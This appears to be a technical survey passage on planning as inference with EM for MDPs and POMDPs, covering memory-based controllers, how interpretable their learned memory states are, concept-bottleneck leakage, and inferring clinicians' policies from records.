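The likelihood for the stopping time T = t + τ is the sum over states of the forward message times the backward message. For T = 2, α₁ and β₁ give 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.256, which is the probability that the robot docks on exactly its third move.

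Toussaint and Storkey number the backward messages by the time left in the run, whereas textbook versions of this calculation number them from the start. The mixture contains a copy of the MDP for every stopping time, and numbering from the start would require a separate backward pass for each copy. With their numbering, one forward sweep and one backward sweep are enough for every copy, because the only evidence in each copy is the reward signal at its end. From a given state with three steps left, the chance of reward is the same whether the whole run lasts five steps or fifty.

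The horizon also doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Toussaint and colleagues advance both sweeps together, and after k steps of each they compute the likelihood for T = 2k. While this likelihood is zero, no run of that length can reach a reward, so the sweeps must continue. They can stop once the discounted likelihood is tiny compared with the total so far. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, three steps of each sweep are enough, since T = 6 adds less than a thousandth to the total. This stopping rule is a heuristic. In the maze with three routes, stopping between two peaks of the posterior over T would miss the longer, safer routes.

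### Refitting the policy

The probability of a complete successful run is a product of the starting probability, the probability of each move's outcome, the policy's probability for each action and the final reward. Taking the logarithm turns this into a sum, in which only the terms log π(a | s) depend on the policy. The M-step picks the new policy that maximises the average of this sum over successful runs, which comes to

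Σ N(s, a) log π_new(a | s),

where N(s, a) is proportional to the number of times that a successful run is expected to include action a in state s. Toussaint and colleagues show that

N(s, a) ∝ α̂(s) × π(a | s) × Q(s, a).

Here α̂(s) combines the forward messages into a discounted frequency of visits to s. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in s and following the current policy afterwards, and it comes from the backward messages. (Q and V are ordinary expected returns here, not the logarithms used with optimality variables.) The best new policy matches the proportions in N, and α̂(s) cancels because it is the same for every action in a state. The update is then

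π_new(a | s) = π(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s).

V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) under the current policy, so an action becomes more probable if it is worth more than that average and less probable if it is worth less. An action that starts with probability zero stays at zero.

The update never makes the policy worse, for a reason that applies to EM in general. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning as Mixture Learning*, Vlassis and Toussaint (2009) define a lower bound equal to the log-likelihood minus the KL divergence from a trial distribution over runs to the true posterior. The E-step sets the trial distribution equal to the posterior, so the divergence is zero and the bound equals the log-likelihood. The M-step then raises the bound, and because the log-likelihood can't be lower than the bound, it rises too.

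### Two actions and a slow climb

An MDP with a single state and two actions can illustrate how fast the policy improves. One action has a reward of 0.8 and the other 0.2, and the policy starts by choosing each with probability 0.5.

With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and each update multiplies the odds in favour of the better action by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Its probability goes from 0.5 to 0.80, 0.94 and 0.98. With γ = 0.9 the robot keeps choosing for ever and earns 0.5 per step on average, so the state has a value of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Both actions have the same expected discounted future reward, 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The Q-values are then 5.3 and 4.7, so the update multiplies the odds by only 1.13. The probability goes from 0.5 to 0.53 and 0.56, and takes 14 updates to pass 0.80 and 44 to pass 0.98.

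The better action is still worth 0.6 more, but EM's update depends on the ratio of the two actions' values, and the large value of the future they share brings that ratio close to 1. The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because the shared future becomes more valuable. By the end, each update multiplies the odds of the better action by only about 1.08. A larger γ also slows learning. With γ = 0.99, the first update raises the probability of the better action to only 0.503.

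The offset in the rewards has a similar effect. Rescaling 0.8 and 0.2 to 1 and 0 leaves the best policy unchanged in this never-ending task, but the first update with γ = 0.9 reaches 0.55 instead of 0.53. Different offsets will lead to the same answer after different amounts of computation, but stopping after ten updates will give different policies.

### The greedy shortcut

On a plain MDP, slow convergence is avoidable. Toussaint and Storkey replace the M-step with a greedy version that gives probability 1 to the action with the highest Q-value in each state. In the two-action example, this finishes in one update for any γ. Repeating the ordinary update without recalculating Q would converge to the same policy, because the odds favouring the best action would grow by the same factor each time.

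With this change, EM becomes policy iteration, a standard method for solving MDPs. Policy iteration computes the value of the current policy in every state, switches each state to the action that looks best given those values, and repeats. The E-step computes the values, because the discount-weighted sum of the backward messages is (1 − γ)V(s), and the same sum for each action is (1 − γ)Q(s, a). The greedy M-step then switches the actions. With exact inference, the two methods make identical policy updates, so greedy EM is also guaranteed to reach the best policy, which EM in general is not.

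On a plain MDP, then, EM offers little that planners did not already have. Its E-step does compute forward messages, which policy iteration does not, and these show which states the robot can reach from its starting point. Toussaint and Storkey used them to skip irrelevant states in a maze of 100 by 100 cells, and found that EM needed fewer evaluations of the transition probabilities than policy iteration or value iteration, another standard method. They warn against making much of this, since a forward pass could be added to the other methods too.

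The stronger argument for EM is that its E-step can use any inference technique. Toussaint and Storkey also solved problems with continuous positions and controls, using a Gaussian distribution for each message. In one problem, larger moves were noisier, and the learned policy made a fairly large first move towards the goal, then smaller and more precise ones, much as a golfer does. However, Gaussian messages are approximations, so EM no longer matches policy iteration, and policy iteration's guarantee no longer applies.

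### Adding a memory variable

Now suppose that the corridor robot cannot see which cell it is in and has only the alcove sensor. Toussaint and colleagues give it a memory variable b. At every step the DBN has these arrows:

- from the state s to the sensor reading y
- from b and y to the action a
- from b and y to the next memory value b′
- from s and a to the next state s′
- in the final step only, from s and a to the reward signal.

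The designer knows the probabilities for the first and fourth of these, and for the reward. The controller consists of three tables, which EM fills in.

| Table | Symbol | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Initial memory | ν(b) | The probability of starting with memory value b |
| Memory transition | λ(b′ \| b, y) | The probability of changing from b to b′ after reading y |
| Action | π(a \| b, y) | The probability of action a, given memory b and reading y |

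For a fixed value of b, the action table is a reactive policy, a rule that maps each sensor reading to an action, so memory selects among reactive policies. In the more common kind of finite-state controller, each memory value (or "node") has its own distribution over actions, and the latest reading affects only which node comes next. This kind needs more nodes for the same task. In one benchmark maze, it needed five nodes, while the controller of Toussaint and colleagues needed two memory values.

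The E-step hardly changes. Memory and state together form a pair (b, s) whose next value depends only on its current one, so the same recursions give messages α(b, s) and β(b, s). Adding these up over time with the discount weights gives α̂(b, s), how often the robot is in state s with memory b, and V(b, s), the expected return from there. The updates are

π_new(a | b, y) ∝ π(a | b, y) × Σ_s α̂(b, s) P(y | s) [R(s, a) + γ Σ_b′,s′ λ(b′ | b, y) P(s′ | s, a) V(b′, s′)]

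λ_new(b′ | b, y) ∝ λ(b′ | b, y) × Σ_s,a,s′ α̂(b, s) P(y | s) π(a | b, y) P(s′ | s, a) V(b′, s′)

ν_new(b) ∝ ν(b) × Σ_s P(s₀ = s) V(b, s).

As before, each of the three multiplies an old probability by a measure of how well that option turns out. The term in square brackets is the value of taking action a in state s. A change of memory scores highly if the robot does well after making it, and a starting memory value scores highly if the robot does well when it starts with that value.

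### Why forward messages now matter

The visit frequencies cancelled in the plain MDP, but they don't cancel here because each entry of the action table covers every state in which the robot might have that memory and that reading. The update has to average over those states, with weights given by α̂(b, s).

Suppose the same combination of memory and reading occurs in both cell 2 and cell 3. Going right is worth 0.86 in cell 2 and 0.88 in cell 3, and going up is worth 0.77 and 0.98. These would be the values if the robot could see its cell from the next step on. If the robot is in cell 2 on 80% of these occasions, right is worth 0.86 on average and up is worth 0.81. If it is in cell 2 on 20% of them, right is worth 0.87 and up is worth 0.93. The backward messages are the same in both cases, so they alone don't determine which action is better.

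The greedy shortcut fails for a related reason. In a plain MDP, each state has its own entry, so improving one state never harms another. In a controller with memory, changing one entry alters behaviour in several states and how often the robot reaches them, so the averages used to choose the change may no longer hold afterwards. Toussaint and colleagues knew of no greedy version that avoided getting stuck immediately.

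Toussaint, Charlin and Poupart (2008), in *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization*, use a compromise. Apart from a little random noise, their update multiplies the best option's probability by 4 and the others by 3, and then renormalises. The odds in favour of the best option grow by a third each time, however small its advantage, so learning no longer slows when the options share a valuable future. In the two-action example with γ = 0.9, the better action's probability would pass 0.98 after 14 updates instead of 44. This update removes the guarantee that the policy never gets worse, but they report steady improvement "most of the time".

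The result also depends on the starting tables. If every entry is exactly uniform, the two memory values lead to the same behaviour, so EM leaves the memory table unchanged. The memory then carries no information, and EM never learns to choose actions differently for different memory values. Toussaint and colleagues therefore add small random numbers to the action and memory tables. They also start the memory table with a strong preference for keeping the current value. With three memory values, the robot initially keeps its current one about three quarters of the time. The designer chose this preference, so a learned memory that changes slowly may reflect the starting table rather than the task.

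### What an iteration costs

Write X for the number of states, B for memory values, A for actions, Y for sensor readings and T_max for the length of the sweeps. Toussaint and colleagues put the cost of one EM iteration at the order of

(T_max + AY) B²X².

They compare this with gradient ascent on a common finite-state controller with N nodes, which nudges every parameter in the direction that increases the return. Using published figures for the cost of one parameter's gradient, they arrive at

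(T_max + AY) N⁴X²Y

for the full gradient. With two memory values against five nodes and the 16 possible readings of a four-bit wall sensor, the second expression is 2,500 times the first. X² is a worst case for both methods, since only transitions with non-zero probability need any work. Measured running times on mazes of increasing size agreed with the analysis.

The comparison somewhat overstates EM's advantage, because much of the gap comes from calculating the gradient one parameter at a time. The factor that multiplies each action probability in EM's update is proportional to the derivative of the return with respect to that probability, so a gradient method could obtain all its derivatives from the same two sweeps. EM still has the practical advantage that its updates automatically produce valid probabilities and need no step size, whereas Toussaint and colleagues had to try three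 ways of keeping the probabilities valid under gradient ascent.

### Where EM gets stuck

Even if each iteration takes little computation, EM may lead to a poor controller. In *Analyzing and Escaping Local Optima in Planning as Inference*, Poupart, Lang and Toussaint (2011) studied the common kind of controller, in which each node has its own action probabilities. They proved that, at any stable stopping point of EM, every option with a positive probability is the best available when one looks only one step ahead and holds all the other tables fixed.

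The best possible controller also meets this condition, but so do many bad ones, for two reasons. First, EM evaluates each node using a single belief state, the average of all the beliefs the robot might hold while in that node. If a node covers one situation where the robot should go left and another where it should go right, EM will find the best single compromise, but its calculation doesn't show that two separate nodes would do better. Second, EM adjusts each table in isolation, so if a new action helps only when later nodes also change, neither change appears worthwhile alone.

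Poupart and colleagues tried two ways of escaping local optima, both of which enlarge the controller. Forward search starts from each node's average belief and looks several steps ahead. When it finds a better choice than the controller's, it adds new nodes for the whole path and gives existing nodes a small probability of moving to them, because EM cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. Node splitting replaces one node with two that initially behave alike, then runs EM again. It tries this for every node to find which split helps most.

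They tested both against SARSOP, a leading POMDP solver at the time, on six standard problems. SARSOP stores the value of belief states as a collection of vectors. One controller node corresponds to one vector, so the sizes can be compared. The table gives the return each method reached, with the number of nodes or vectors in brackets.

| Problem | EM with forward search | EM with node splitting | SARSOP, any size | SARSOP, small |
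|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese-taxi | 2.47 (19) | −20.0 (30) | 2.48 (168) | −6.38 (40) |
| Heaven-and-hell | 8.64 (16) | 0.00 (30) | 8.64 (1,720) | 0.45 (55) |
| Chain-of-chains | 157.1 (11) | 157.1 (23) | 157.1 (10) | 157.1 (10) |
| Hallway2 | 0.41 (40) | 0.43 (40) | 0.44 (3,295) | 0.11 (50) |
| Hallway | 0.92 (40) | 0.95 (40) | 1.01 (4,056) | 0.15 (49) |
| Machine | 62.6 (19) | 63.0 (16) | 63.2 (1,262) | 35.7 (42) |

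In cheese-taxi and heaven-and-hell, a good policy includes a long sequence of actions, and any small departure from it greatly reduces the reward. Node splitting, which changes one node at a time, never found the sequence, and neither did restarting EM from random tables. Forward search found it because it can add a whole sequence at once. On the last three problems, node splitting did slightly better because it reruns EM before evaluating each change.

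Forward search also guarantees that if a search to depth d finds no improvement, the controller's return is within (r_max − r_min)γᵈ/(1 − γ) of the best possible. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, getting within 0.1 of the best requires a depth of 44. This guarantee is of little use in practice because the number of paths to check grows as (actions × observations)ᵈ. At depth 44, even the corridor robot, with three actions and two readings, would have about 10³⁴ paths. In practice the search stops at a time limit, and the gap between the controller and the best one remains unknown.

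The comparison with SARSOP favours EM when the controller has to be small. A person could read through EM's 16 nodes for heaven-and-hell, but would struggle with SARSOP's 1,720 vectors. When size does not matter, SARSOP matched or beat both versions of EM on every problem, given 100,000 seconds for each. These results are from 2011 and cover only small problems, so they are weak evidence of how EM would compare with present-day solvers. Grześ and Poupart (2015), in *Incremental Policy Iteration with Guaranteed Escape from Local Optima in POMDP Planning*, developed a form of policy iteration that also produces small controllers and includes a way to escape local optima.

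### Hierarchies, teams and unknown models

Because the controller is part of the DBN, a designer can give it more structure without otherwise changing the algorithm. In the hierarchical controllers of Toussaint, Charlin and Poupart, memory has several levels. A node at the upper level hands control to nodes at the lower level and changes only when they have finished. Toussaint and colleagues also tried a "factored" version, which keeps the levels but lets an upper node change before the lower ones have finished.

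Splitting memory in this way saves parameters. A flat controller with 100 nodes, for a problem with 7 actions and 10 observations, has about 100,000 parameters. Two levels of 10 nodes each also have 100 configurations but need only about 20,000 parameters. Having fewer parameters rules out some policies, but on the three problems used to compare flat and layered controllers, the factored version found the best policies once it had enough nodes. The strict hierarchy got stuck more often, although it had fewer parameters to fit.

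EM's main weakness was still that it could get stuck in local optima. On cheese-taxi, ten runs of EM took about five minutes each and scored −9 on average, with a best score of 2.25. HSVI2, another POMDP solver, reached 2.53 in under a second. On a larger problem, prompting a person through the steps of washing their hands, EM produced a controller in 11 minutes, while HSVI2 still had no solution when the experimenters stopped it after 12 hours.

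EM also extends to decentralised POMDPs, in which several agents work towards a shared reward but each chooses its actions from its own observations. Kumar and Zilberstein (2010), in *Anytime Planning for Decentralized POMDPs Using Expectation Maximization*, put all the agents' controllers into one mixture of DBNs and fitted them together. Their results compared favourably with those of the best solvers of the time. Song, Liao and Carin, in *Solving DEC-POMDPs by Expectation Maximization of Value Functions*, evaluate the controllers by solving Bellman's equation and use EM only to improve them, without the mixture. The multiplicative update can therefore be used without the random stopping time that originally justified it.

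When the transition probabilities are unknown, the robot can learn by acting, and the E-step consists of collecting runs and weighting them by reward. A direct translation of the mixture uses only the last reward in each run, which Vlassis and Toussaint found very wasteful. They redistribute the discounting so that every reward counts. The robot draws a maximum length for each run, so it reaches step t with probability δᵗ, where δ is between γ and 1. The reward at step t then gets a weight proportional to (γ/δ)ᵗ, and multiplying the two gives the usual discount, γᵗ.

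The algorithm can also get stuck if it samples too few runs. On a small chain-shaped MDP, it found the best policy every time with 50 runs per iteration, but often settled on a worse one with 10. Wu, Zilberstein and Jennings (2013), in *Monte-Carlo Expectation Maximization for Decentralized POMDPs*, had to improve the sampling in several ways before the approach worked well for teams. They then applied it to problems with thousands of agents.

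Vlassis, Toussaint and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Model-free Robot Control by a Monte Carlo EM Algorithm*, adapted the method to robot controllers with continuous parameters. They showed that PoWER, an existing algorithm for robot learning, is the special case in which every run has the same length. That length was hard to choose because the best value varied between problems and even between starting points on the same problem. Drawing it at random removed the need to choose and, in a simulated task with a rare reward, led the robot to the reward more often. Some methods that sample runs still need a known model, and Vlassis and colleagues class the Markov chain Monte Carlo method of Hoffman and colleagues as one of these.

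## What do the learned memory states stand for?

Toussaint and colleagues trained controllers on a series of mazes and could describe most of the resulting memory values in a short phrase, even though EM adjusts a controller's memory table only to make reward more likely, not to make the values interpretable.

### Halls, corridors and junctions

The agent in most of these mazes is a "turtle", a simulated robot that faces one of four directions. It can move forward, turn left, turn right or wait, and 10% of the time it does not respond to the command. Its only sensor shows whether there is a wall directly ahead, behind, to the left and to the right, which gives 16 possible readings. When it reaches the goal, it goes straight back to the start.

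The first maze contains halls so wide that a turtle in the middle has no wall next to it. The sensor gives a blank reading there and at the halls' entrances and exits, so the turtle easily gets lost. With two memory values, EM found a policy that follows walls and uses the memory only at the entrances and exits. If the reading is blank and the memory is 1, the turtle turns left and changes its memory to 2. If the reading is blank and the memory is 2, it goes forward and changes its memory back to 1. This is how a robot that keeps a wall on its left gets around the end of the wall. Without memory, the turtle could not reliably turn and then step forward, because the reading is blank both times.

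Memory value 2 means that the turtle has just tried to turn left, whether or not it succeeded. The memory update depends on the old memory value and the reading, not on whether the move worked. When a turn fails, the memory still changes to 2, and the turtle then goes straight ahead instead of around the corner. An auditor who wants to bound the chance of failure would need to know that value 2 doesn't guarantee a completed turn.

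In the second maze, the turtle must turn left, right, right and left at four T-junctions to reach the goal, so it has to keep track of how many junctions it has passed. With three memory values, EM found a policy that follows corridors whatever the memory is and uses the memory to decide which way to turn. The values mark corridors, but there are four corridors and only three values, so at least one value has to cover two corridors. The two right turns need different values, or the turtle could not tell them apart and would not know when to stop turning right. The two left turns can share a value, because the last one leads to the goal. That value would then mean "left at the next junction" and would not identify a single corridor.

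Three memory values were also enough for a third maze, which has the same four turns but bending corridors. Toussaint and colleagues state that a standard finite-state controller would need more nodes, though they do not report training one on this maze. In a standard controller, the action depends on the current node and not on the latest reading, so following a bending corridor takes separate nodes for going forward, turning left and turning right. If the controller also has to remember three things, it may need nine nodes.

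The largest maze has 379 locations and combines corridors, rooms and junctions. In this maze, Toussaint and colleagues also tried a simpler robot that moves north, south, east or west. With three memory values, EM converged reliably over 100 runs for each of two goals. They measured performance by converting the likelihood into an average number of moves between rewards, which one can compare with the length of the shortest route. With γ = 0.99, for example, a likelihood of 0.0153 corresponds to one reward every 50 moves.

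The turtle again used its memory only in halls and at junctions. Toussaint and colleagues then gave it a new goal and started EM from the action table learned for the old one. The two routes had little in common, but the turtle learned much faster than from a fresh start, especially in the early iterations. The comparison used single runs, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain, but it suggests that the action table contained a corridor-following skill that was not tied to one destination.

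### Why these memories were readable

Several features of the set-up probably made the memory states easier to interpret. With three memory values and 16 readings, the action table has 48 rows, few enough for a person to read. The readings already had a meaning, since each one describes the walls around the turtle. Each memory value selects a whole reactive policy instead of a single action, so the details of following a corridor are in the action table, and the memory needs to change only when the turtle's situation does.

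The starting tables were biased towards keeping the current value, which also favoured this kind of memory. After training, the turtle can keep a value for as long as the corridor lasts. Finally, the mazes consist of parts that have names, such as corridors and junctions. In a task without such parts, a memory could be just as useful without matching any familiar word. Toussaint and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

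They worked out what the memory values meant by inspection after training. For the maze with bending corridors, they drew one map per memory value and shaded each location by how often the turtle was there with that value. Different corridors were shaded on different maps, and they concluded that the memory values "mainly" represent corridors. They did not test whether another person would give the values the same names. Drawing the maps also requires the turtle's true location, which the turtle never observes, so an auditor needs the model of the maze or some way of tracking the turtle.

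### Controllers that act alike

An accurate map of this kind can still mislead, because the likelihood depends on the controller only through its behaviour. Two controllers that always act alike have the same likelihood, whatever their memories contain. The simplest example is swapping the labels of two memory values. One can also split a memory value into several, as Poupart and colleagues do to escape local optima. They replace one node with two that divide the old node's probability of being entered, and the likelihood stays the same until EM starts adjusting them.

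The turtle's rule for halls shows how splitting can create a false meaning. The table gives two simplified versions of that controller, one with two memory values and one with four. Both start with memory 1.

| Controller | Memory | Blank reading | Any other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two values | 1 | Turn left, change to 2 | Follow the wall, stay at 1 |
| Two values | 2 | Go forward, change to 1 | Never happens |
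| Four values | 1 | Turn left, change to 2 | Follow the wall, stay at 1 |
| Four values | 2 | Go forward, change to 3 | Never happens |
| Four values | 3 | Turn left, change to 4 | Follow the wall, stay at 3 |
| Four values | 4 | Go forward, change to 1 | Never happens |

Memory values 1 and 3 of the larger controller correspond to value 1 of the smaller, and values 2 and 4 correspond to value 2. The controllers start in corresponding values. For every reading, corresponding values produce the same action and lead to corresponding next values. The two controllers therefore take the same actions for any sequence of readings, so they have the same likelihood in every maze, for every reward and discount factor.

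Suppose the turtle goes around one corner to enter a hall and another to leave it. The larger controller's memory is 1 on the way to the hall, 3 inside it and 1 again afterwards. A map would show value 3 only inside the hall, so anyone looking at it would label that value "in the hall". The label correctly describes where the turtle is, but it doesn't explain what the turtle does, because changing the memory from 3 to 1 in the hall would not change any later action. In the maze with T-junctions, by contrast, changing the memory halfway along a corridor can send the turtle the wrong way at the next junction.

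The maps show what a memory value correlates with. Finding out what would change if the value were different requires tracing the controller's rules or changing the memory during a run.

The entries marked "never happens" can also differ, because any value there gives the same likelihood. Turning on the spot in a cell without walls gives another blank reading, so memory 2 never occurs with any other reading. An auditor would be wrong to read one of these entries as a description of the turtle's behaviour, although it could start to matter if someone moved the turtle to a different maze or replaced its sensor.

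### An internal forecast

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves a similar result for policies with an internal variable that stands for the future. A world-action model first predicts a future image or state and then chooses an action to go with it. A direct policy goes from the history of observations and actions straight to the next action. Yu shows that one can turn any world-action model into a direct policy by averaging over its predictions:

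π(a | h) = Σ_y P(y | h) × P(a | h, y),

where h is the history and y is the predicted future. The direct policy produces the same distribution of complete runs in every environment with the same observations and actions. No test that looks only at those runs can tell the two apart, whether it measures reward, success or safety.

Suppose a robot at a junction first predicts which corridor it will end up in, choosing left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. It then turns left with probability 0.9 if it predicted left and 0.2 if it predicted right, so it turns left with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 overall. A second robot predicts left with probability 0.3, and turns left with probability 0.9 if it predicted left and 0.6 if it predicted right, which also gives 0.69. A third turns left 69% of the time and predicts nothing. The first two robots make opposite predictions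 most of the time, but an observer who sees only which way the robots turn can't tell any of the three apart.

The same averaging turns a finite-state controller into a policy that acts identically but has no memory variable. The memory value b replaces y, and the probability of b given the history replaces P(y | h). The new policy would need the whole history, so it is usually much harder to store and read. So behaviour alone cannot show whether a controller has a separate memory variable, or whether its memory has a particular meaning.

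Yu's result covers models that sample a future from their predictions. If the first two robots instead always acted on their more probable forecast, the first would turn left 90% of the time and the second 60%, and an observer could distinguish them. Even where the result applies, the internal variable can make learning easier, because knowing what happened next often helps to explain why the demonstrator chose an action. When the model learns from recorded futures, those recordings also give the variable a meaning that behaviour alone would not.

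### What can fix a meaning

A designer can most reliably fix a variable's meaning by specifying its probabilities and keeping EM from changing them, as with the turtle's location. A belief state is a memory whose meaning is fixed in this way, but it requires a probability for every state.

Another option is to minimize the memory by merging values that always lead to the same future actions. This would reduce the four-value controller above to two values and remove the false label "in the hall". If a controller is deterministic and all its entries matter, the smallest equivalent controller is unique apart from its labels, by a standard result in automata theory. If some entries never matter, there can be several smallest controllers.

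However, a larger controller can be easier to interpret than the smallest one. With four memory values, the turtle in the T-junction maze could use one for each corridor, so each value would stand for a place. With three, one value has to cover two corridors. A small memory tends to record only what the agent needs for its next decisions, so "left at the next junction" is often a more accurate label for a value than the name of a place.

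A designer can also restrict when the memory may change. If the probability of changing memory is set to zero except at junctions, EM cannot raise it, and each value must describe something settled at the last junction. A strict hierarchical controller has a similar rule for its upper level. The starting tables of Toussaint and colleagues are a weaker restriction, since EM can remove the initial bias toward keeping the same value. Any strict rule may exclude the best policy. This one would rule out the turtle's method for getting around corners in halls, which changes memory where there is no junction.

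The remaining option is to train some of the variables to match labels that people have supplied. Researchers have tested this extensively with concept bottleneck models, mostly image classifiers. These neural networks first predict a set of named concepts, such as "black wings", and then use those predictions to choose a final label, such as a species of bird. A person can correct a predicted concept and see whether the final label changes.

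### When a labelled variable carries something else

Even a variable that matches its label perfectly can carry other information. Suppose a network controls the turtle, and one of its variables is meant to indicate whether the turtle is at a junction. The variable is 0.1 away from junctions. At a junction, it is 0.8 if the correct turn is left and 0.9 if it is right. Rounded to 0 (no) or 1 (yes), the variable is always correct. But the part of the network that selects the action can use the unrounded value to determine which way to turn.

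Researchers call this leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy possible with the true concepts alone. If left and right turns are equally common, knowing only that there is a junction is enough to choose the correct turn half the time. The network is always correct, so the leakage is 50 percentage points. A person who tries to correct the output by changing it from 0.8 to exactly 1 would erase the information about direction and could make the turtle perform worse.

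Parisini and Chakraborti (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish leakage of information about the final task, as in this example, from leakage of information about other concepts. They developed a score for each and found that the scores strongly predict how models behave when people edit concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both kinds of score for four architectures, with one training run each. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for task leakage and 0.012 for leakage between concepts. A probabilistic version had the highest scores, 0.108 and 0.041. An architecture that predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts, had the lowest, 0.002 and 0. Since that architecture's concepts do not determine its decision, a low leakage score does not prove that the named variables explain what a model does.

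Rounding the concept to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the turtle's network. In the terms of *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the outputs 0.8 and 0.9 are sufficient, because they keep all the information about the concept, but not minimal, because they keep other information too. Rounding makes them minimal, but the turtle then cannot tell which way to turn, because the named concept alone is not enough for the task. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes research that attributes leakage to bottlenecks that are too small, and that adds unlabelled variables to hold the missing information. For the turtle, this would mean a labelled junction variable alongside an unlabelled memory. The labelled variable would be easier to trust, but someone would still have to find out what the memory stands for.

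Researchers disagree about how much leakage to accept. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that leakage about the task can be useful if it is well controlled, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is often necessary, since real sets of concepts are rarely complete. His main example is a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unlabelled variables. It identified 73% of birds correctly, against 48% for a model designed to prevent leakage, and the two models predicted the concepts almost equally well.

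The larger model also seemed to use the concepts in much the same way. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five variables with the most weight for each species, and the two models shared an average of 4.3. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. The first overlap depended on an extra training term that penalises wrong answers when all the concept predictions are replaced with their true values. Without this term, the overlap fell to 2.0, and correcting the concepts no longer improved the model's answers.

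Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage does little harm, because a non-leaky model with incomplete concepts cannot fully explain its predictions either. This is less convincing for an audit, because a reader can calculate the non-leaky model's answer from its 22 concept scores, even when the answer is wrong. With the larger model, the reader would also need the values of 500 unnamed variables. Many small weights can together change a decision, even if the five largest weights are nearly the same.

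The training term may be more useful to designers of controllers. Espinosa Zarlenga also applied it to an ordinary network that had never been trained to predict concepts. During training, he set chosen neurons to the true values of the concepts and penalised the network if its final answer was wrong. After training, correcting those neurons improved the network's answers. Even without correction, the neurons distinguished cases where a concept was present from cases where it was absent, with an average score of 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. A designer could try the same with a turtle's memory by setting it to a chosen value for each corridor during training and rewarding the correct turn. The memory's meaning would then come from what happens when someone changes it, which a map of correlations cannot show.

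## Can the policy behind recorded decisions be recovered and audited?

An auditor can read the tables of a trained controller, but a doctor's policy has to be inferred from records of what the doctor saw and did. To recover it, researchers fit a model to those records, using mathematics close to that of planning by inference. When EM learns a controller, its E-step conditions on an imagined success, but here it conditions on the recorded decisions, so the fitted policy makes those decisions likely whether or not they were good.

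### Fitting beliefs and choices together

INTERPOLE, a method that Alihan Hüyük and colleagues published in 2021, models a doctor as acting on a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state the patient could be in. The analyst names these states in advance. For Alzheimer's disease, they are normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. The three probabilities add up to 1, so one can draw each belief as a point in a triangle with a state at each corner.

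The model has two parts. The first is a rule for updating the belief b after an action a and a test result z:

b′(s′) ∝ O(z | a, s′) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

T gives the probability of moving between stages of the disease, and O gives the probability of each result at each stage. This is Bayes' rule, but T and O are the probabilities the doctor seems to use, which may be wrong.

The second part turns beliefs into actions. Each action has a point μ_a in the plane of the triangle, and the doctor favours actions whose points are close to the current belief:

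π(a | b) ∝ exp(−η‖b − μ_a‖²)

Beliefs at equal distances from two points form a straight boundary, so the triangle divides into one region per action. Suppose "order a scan" is at (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and "no scan" is at (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), where the coordinates are the probabilities of the three stages, in order from normal to dementia. A doctor's belief of (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) is closer to the first point, and with η = 5 the doctor orders a scan with probability 0.86. That probability is 0.5 with η = 0 and above 0.99 with η = 20.

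The fitting procedure estimates T, O, the starting belief, η and the action points. It draws their initial values at random from a prior distribution, which is its only sampling step. The E-step then uses forward and backward messages to infer each patient's hidden stages from the record. The M-step has no simple formula like the one for controllers, so it adjusts the parameters by gradient steps until none raises the expected log-posterior further. The procedure returns only the most probable set of parameters it has found, so an auditor does not see which other sets fit the doctor's decisions almost as well.

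A more common approach, inverse reinforcement learning, estimates a reward function under which the recorded actions are optimal or nearly optimal. With hidden states, this requires solving a planning problem for every candidate reward function. Hüyük and colleagues prove that the gradient needed to fit such a model is intractable, while the gradient for their own model is easy to compute.

### What the experiments recovered

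In the first simulation, a doctor monitors a patient who is either healthy or diseased, and can stop at any visit to declare a diagnosis. In a second version, the doctor wrongly believes that the test misses the disease less often than it does. Hüyük and colleagues compared INTERPOLE with methods including a version of inverse reinforcement learning and a recurrent neural network that only copies actions. Belief errors are KL divergences in thousandths, and lower is better throughout.

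| Method | Belief error, accurate doctor | Stopping-time error, accurate doctor | Belief error, biased doctor | Stopping-time error, biased doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERPOLE | 0.6 | 5.38 | 3.8 | 2.14 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 26.1 | 5.42 | 84.9 | 3.12 |
| Recurrent network | none to compare | 5.91 | none to compare | 2.22 |

For the accurate doctor, inverse reinforcement learning predicted stopping times about as well as INTERPOLE, but its belief error was more than 40 times as large. Accurate predictions of a doctor's decisions are therefore weak evidence that a model has the doctor's reasons right.

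The biased doctor tended to declare a patient healthy after two negative results, when about 90% confident. INTERPOLE identified this confidence threshold. A rival method, which first estimated how the test really behaves, matched the doctor's behaviour but got the threshold wrong.

The real data covered 1,737 patients from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, seen every six months. The models predicted whether the doctor would order an MRI scan at each visit. INTERPOLE scored 0.60 on AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen visit with a scan above one without. The recurrent network scored 0.61, and guessing scores 0.5. Neither model predicts scans well, so a doctor's decision that departs from the model may not be a mistake.

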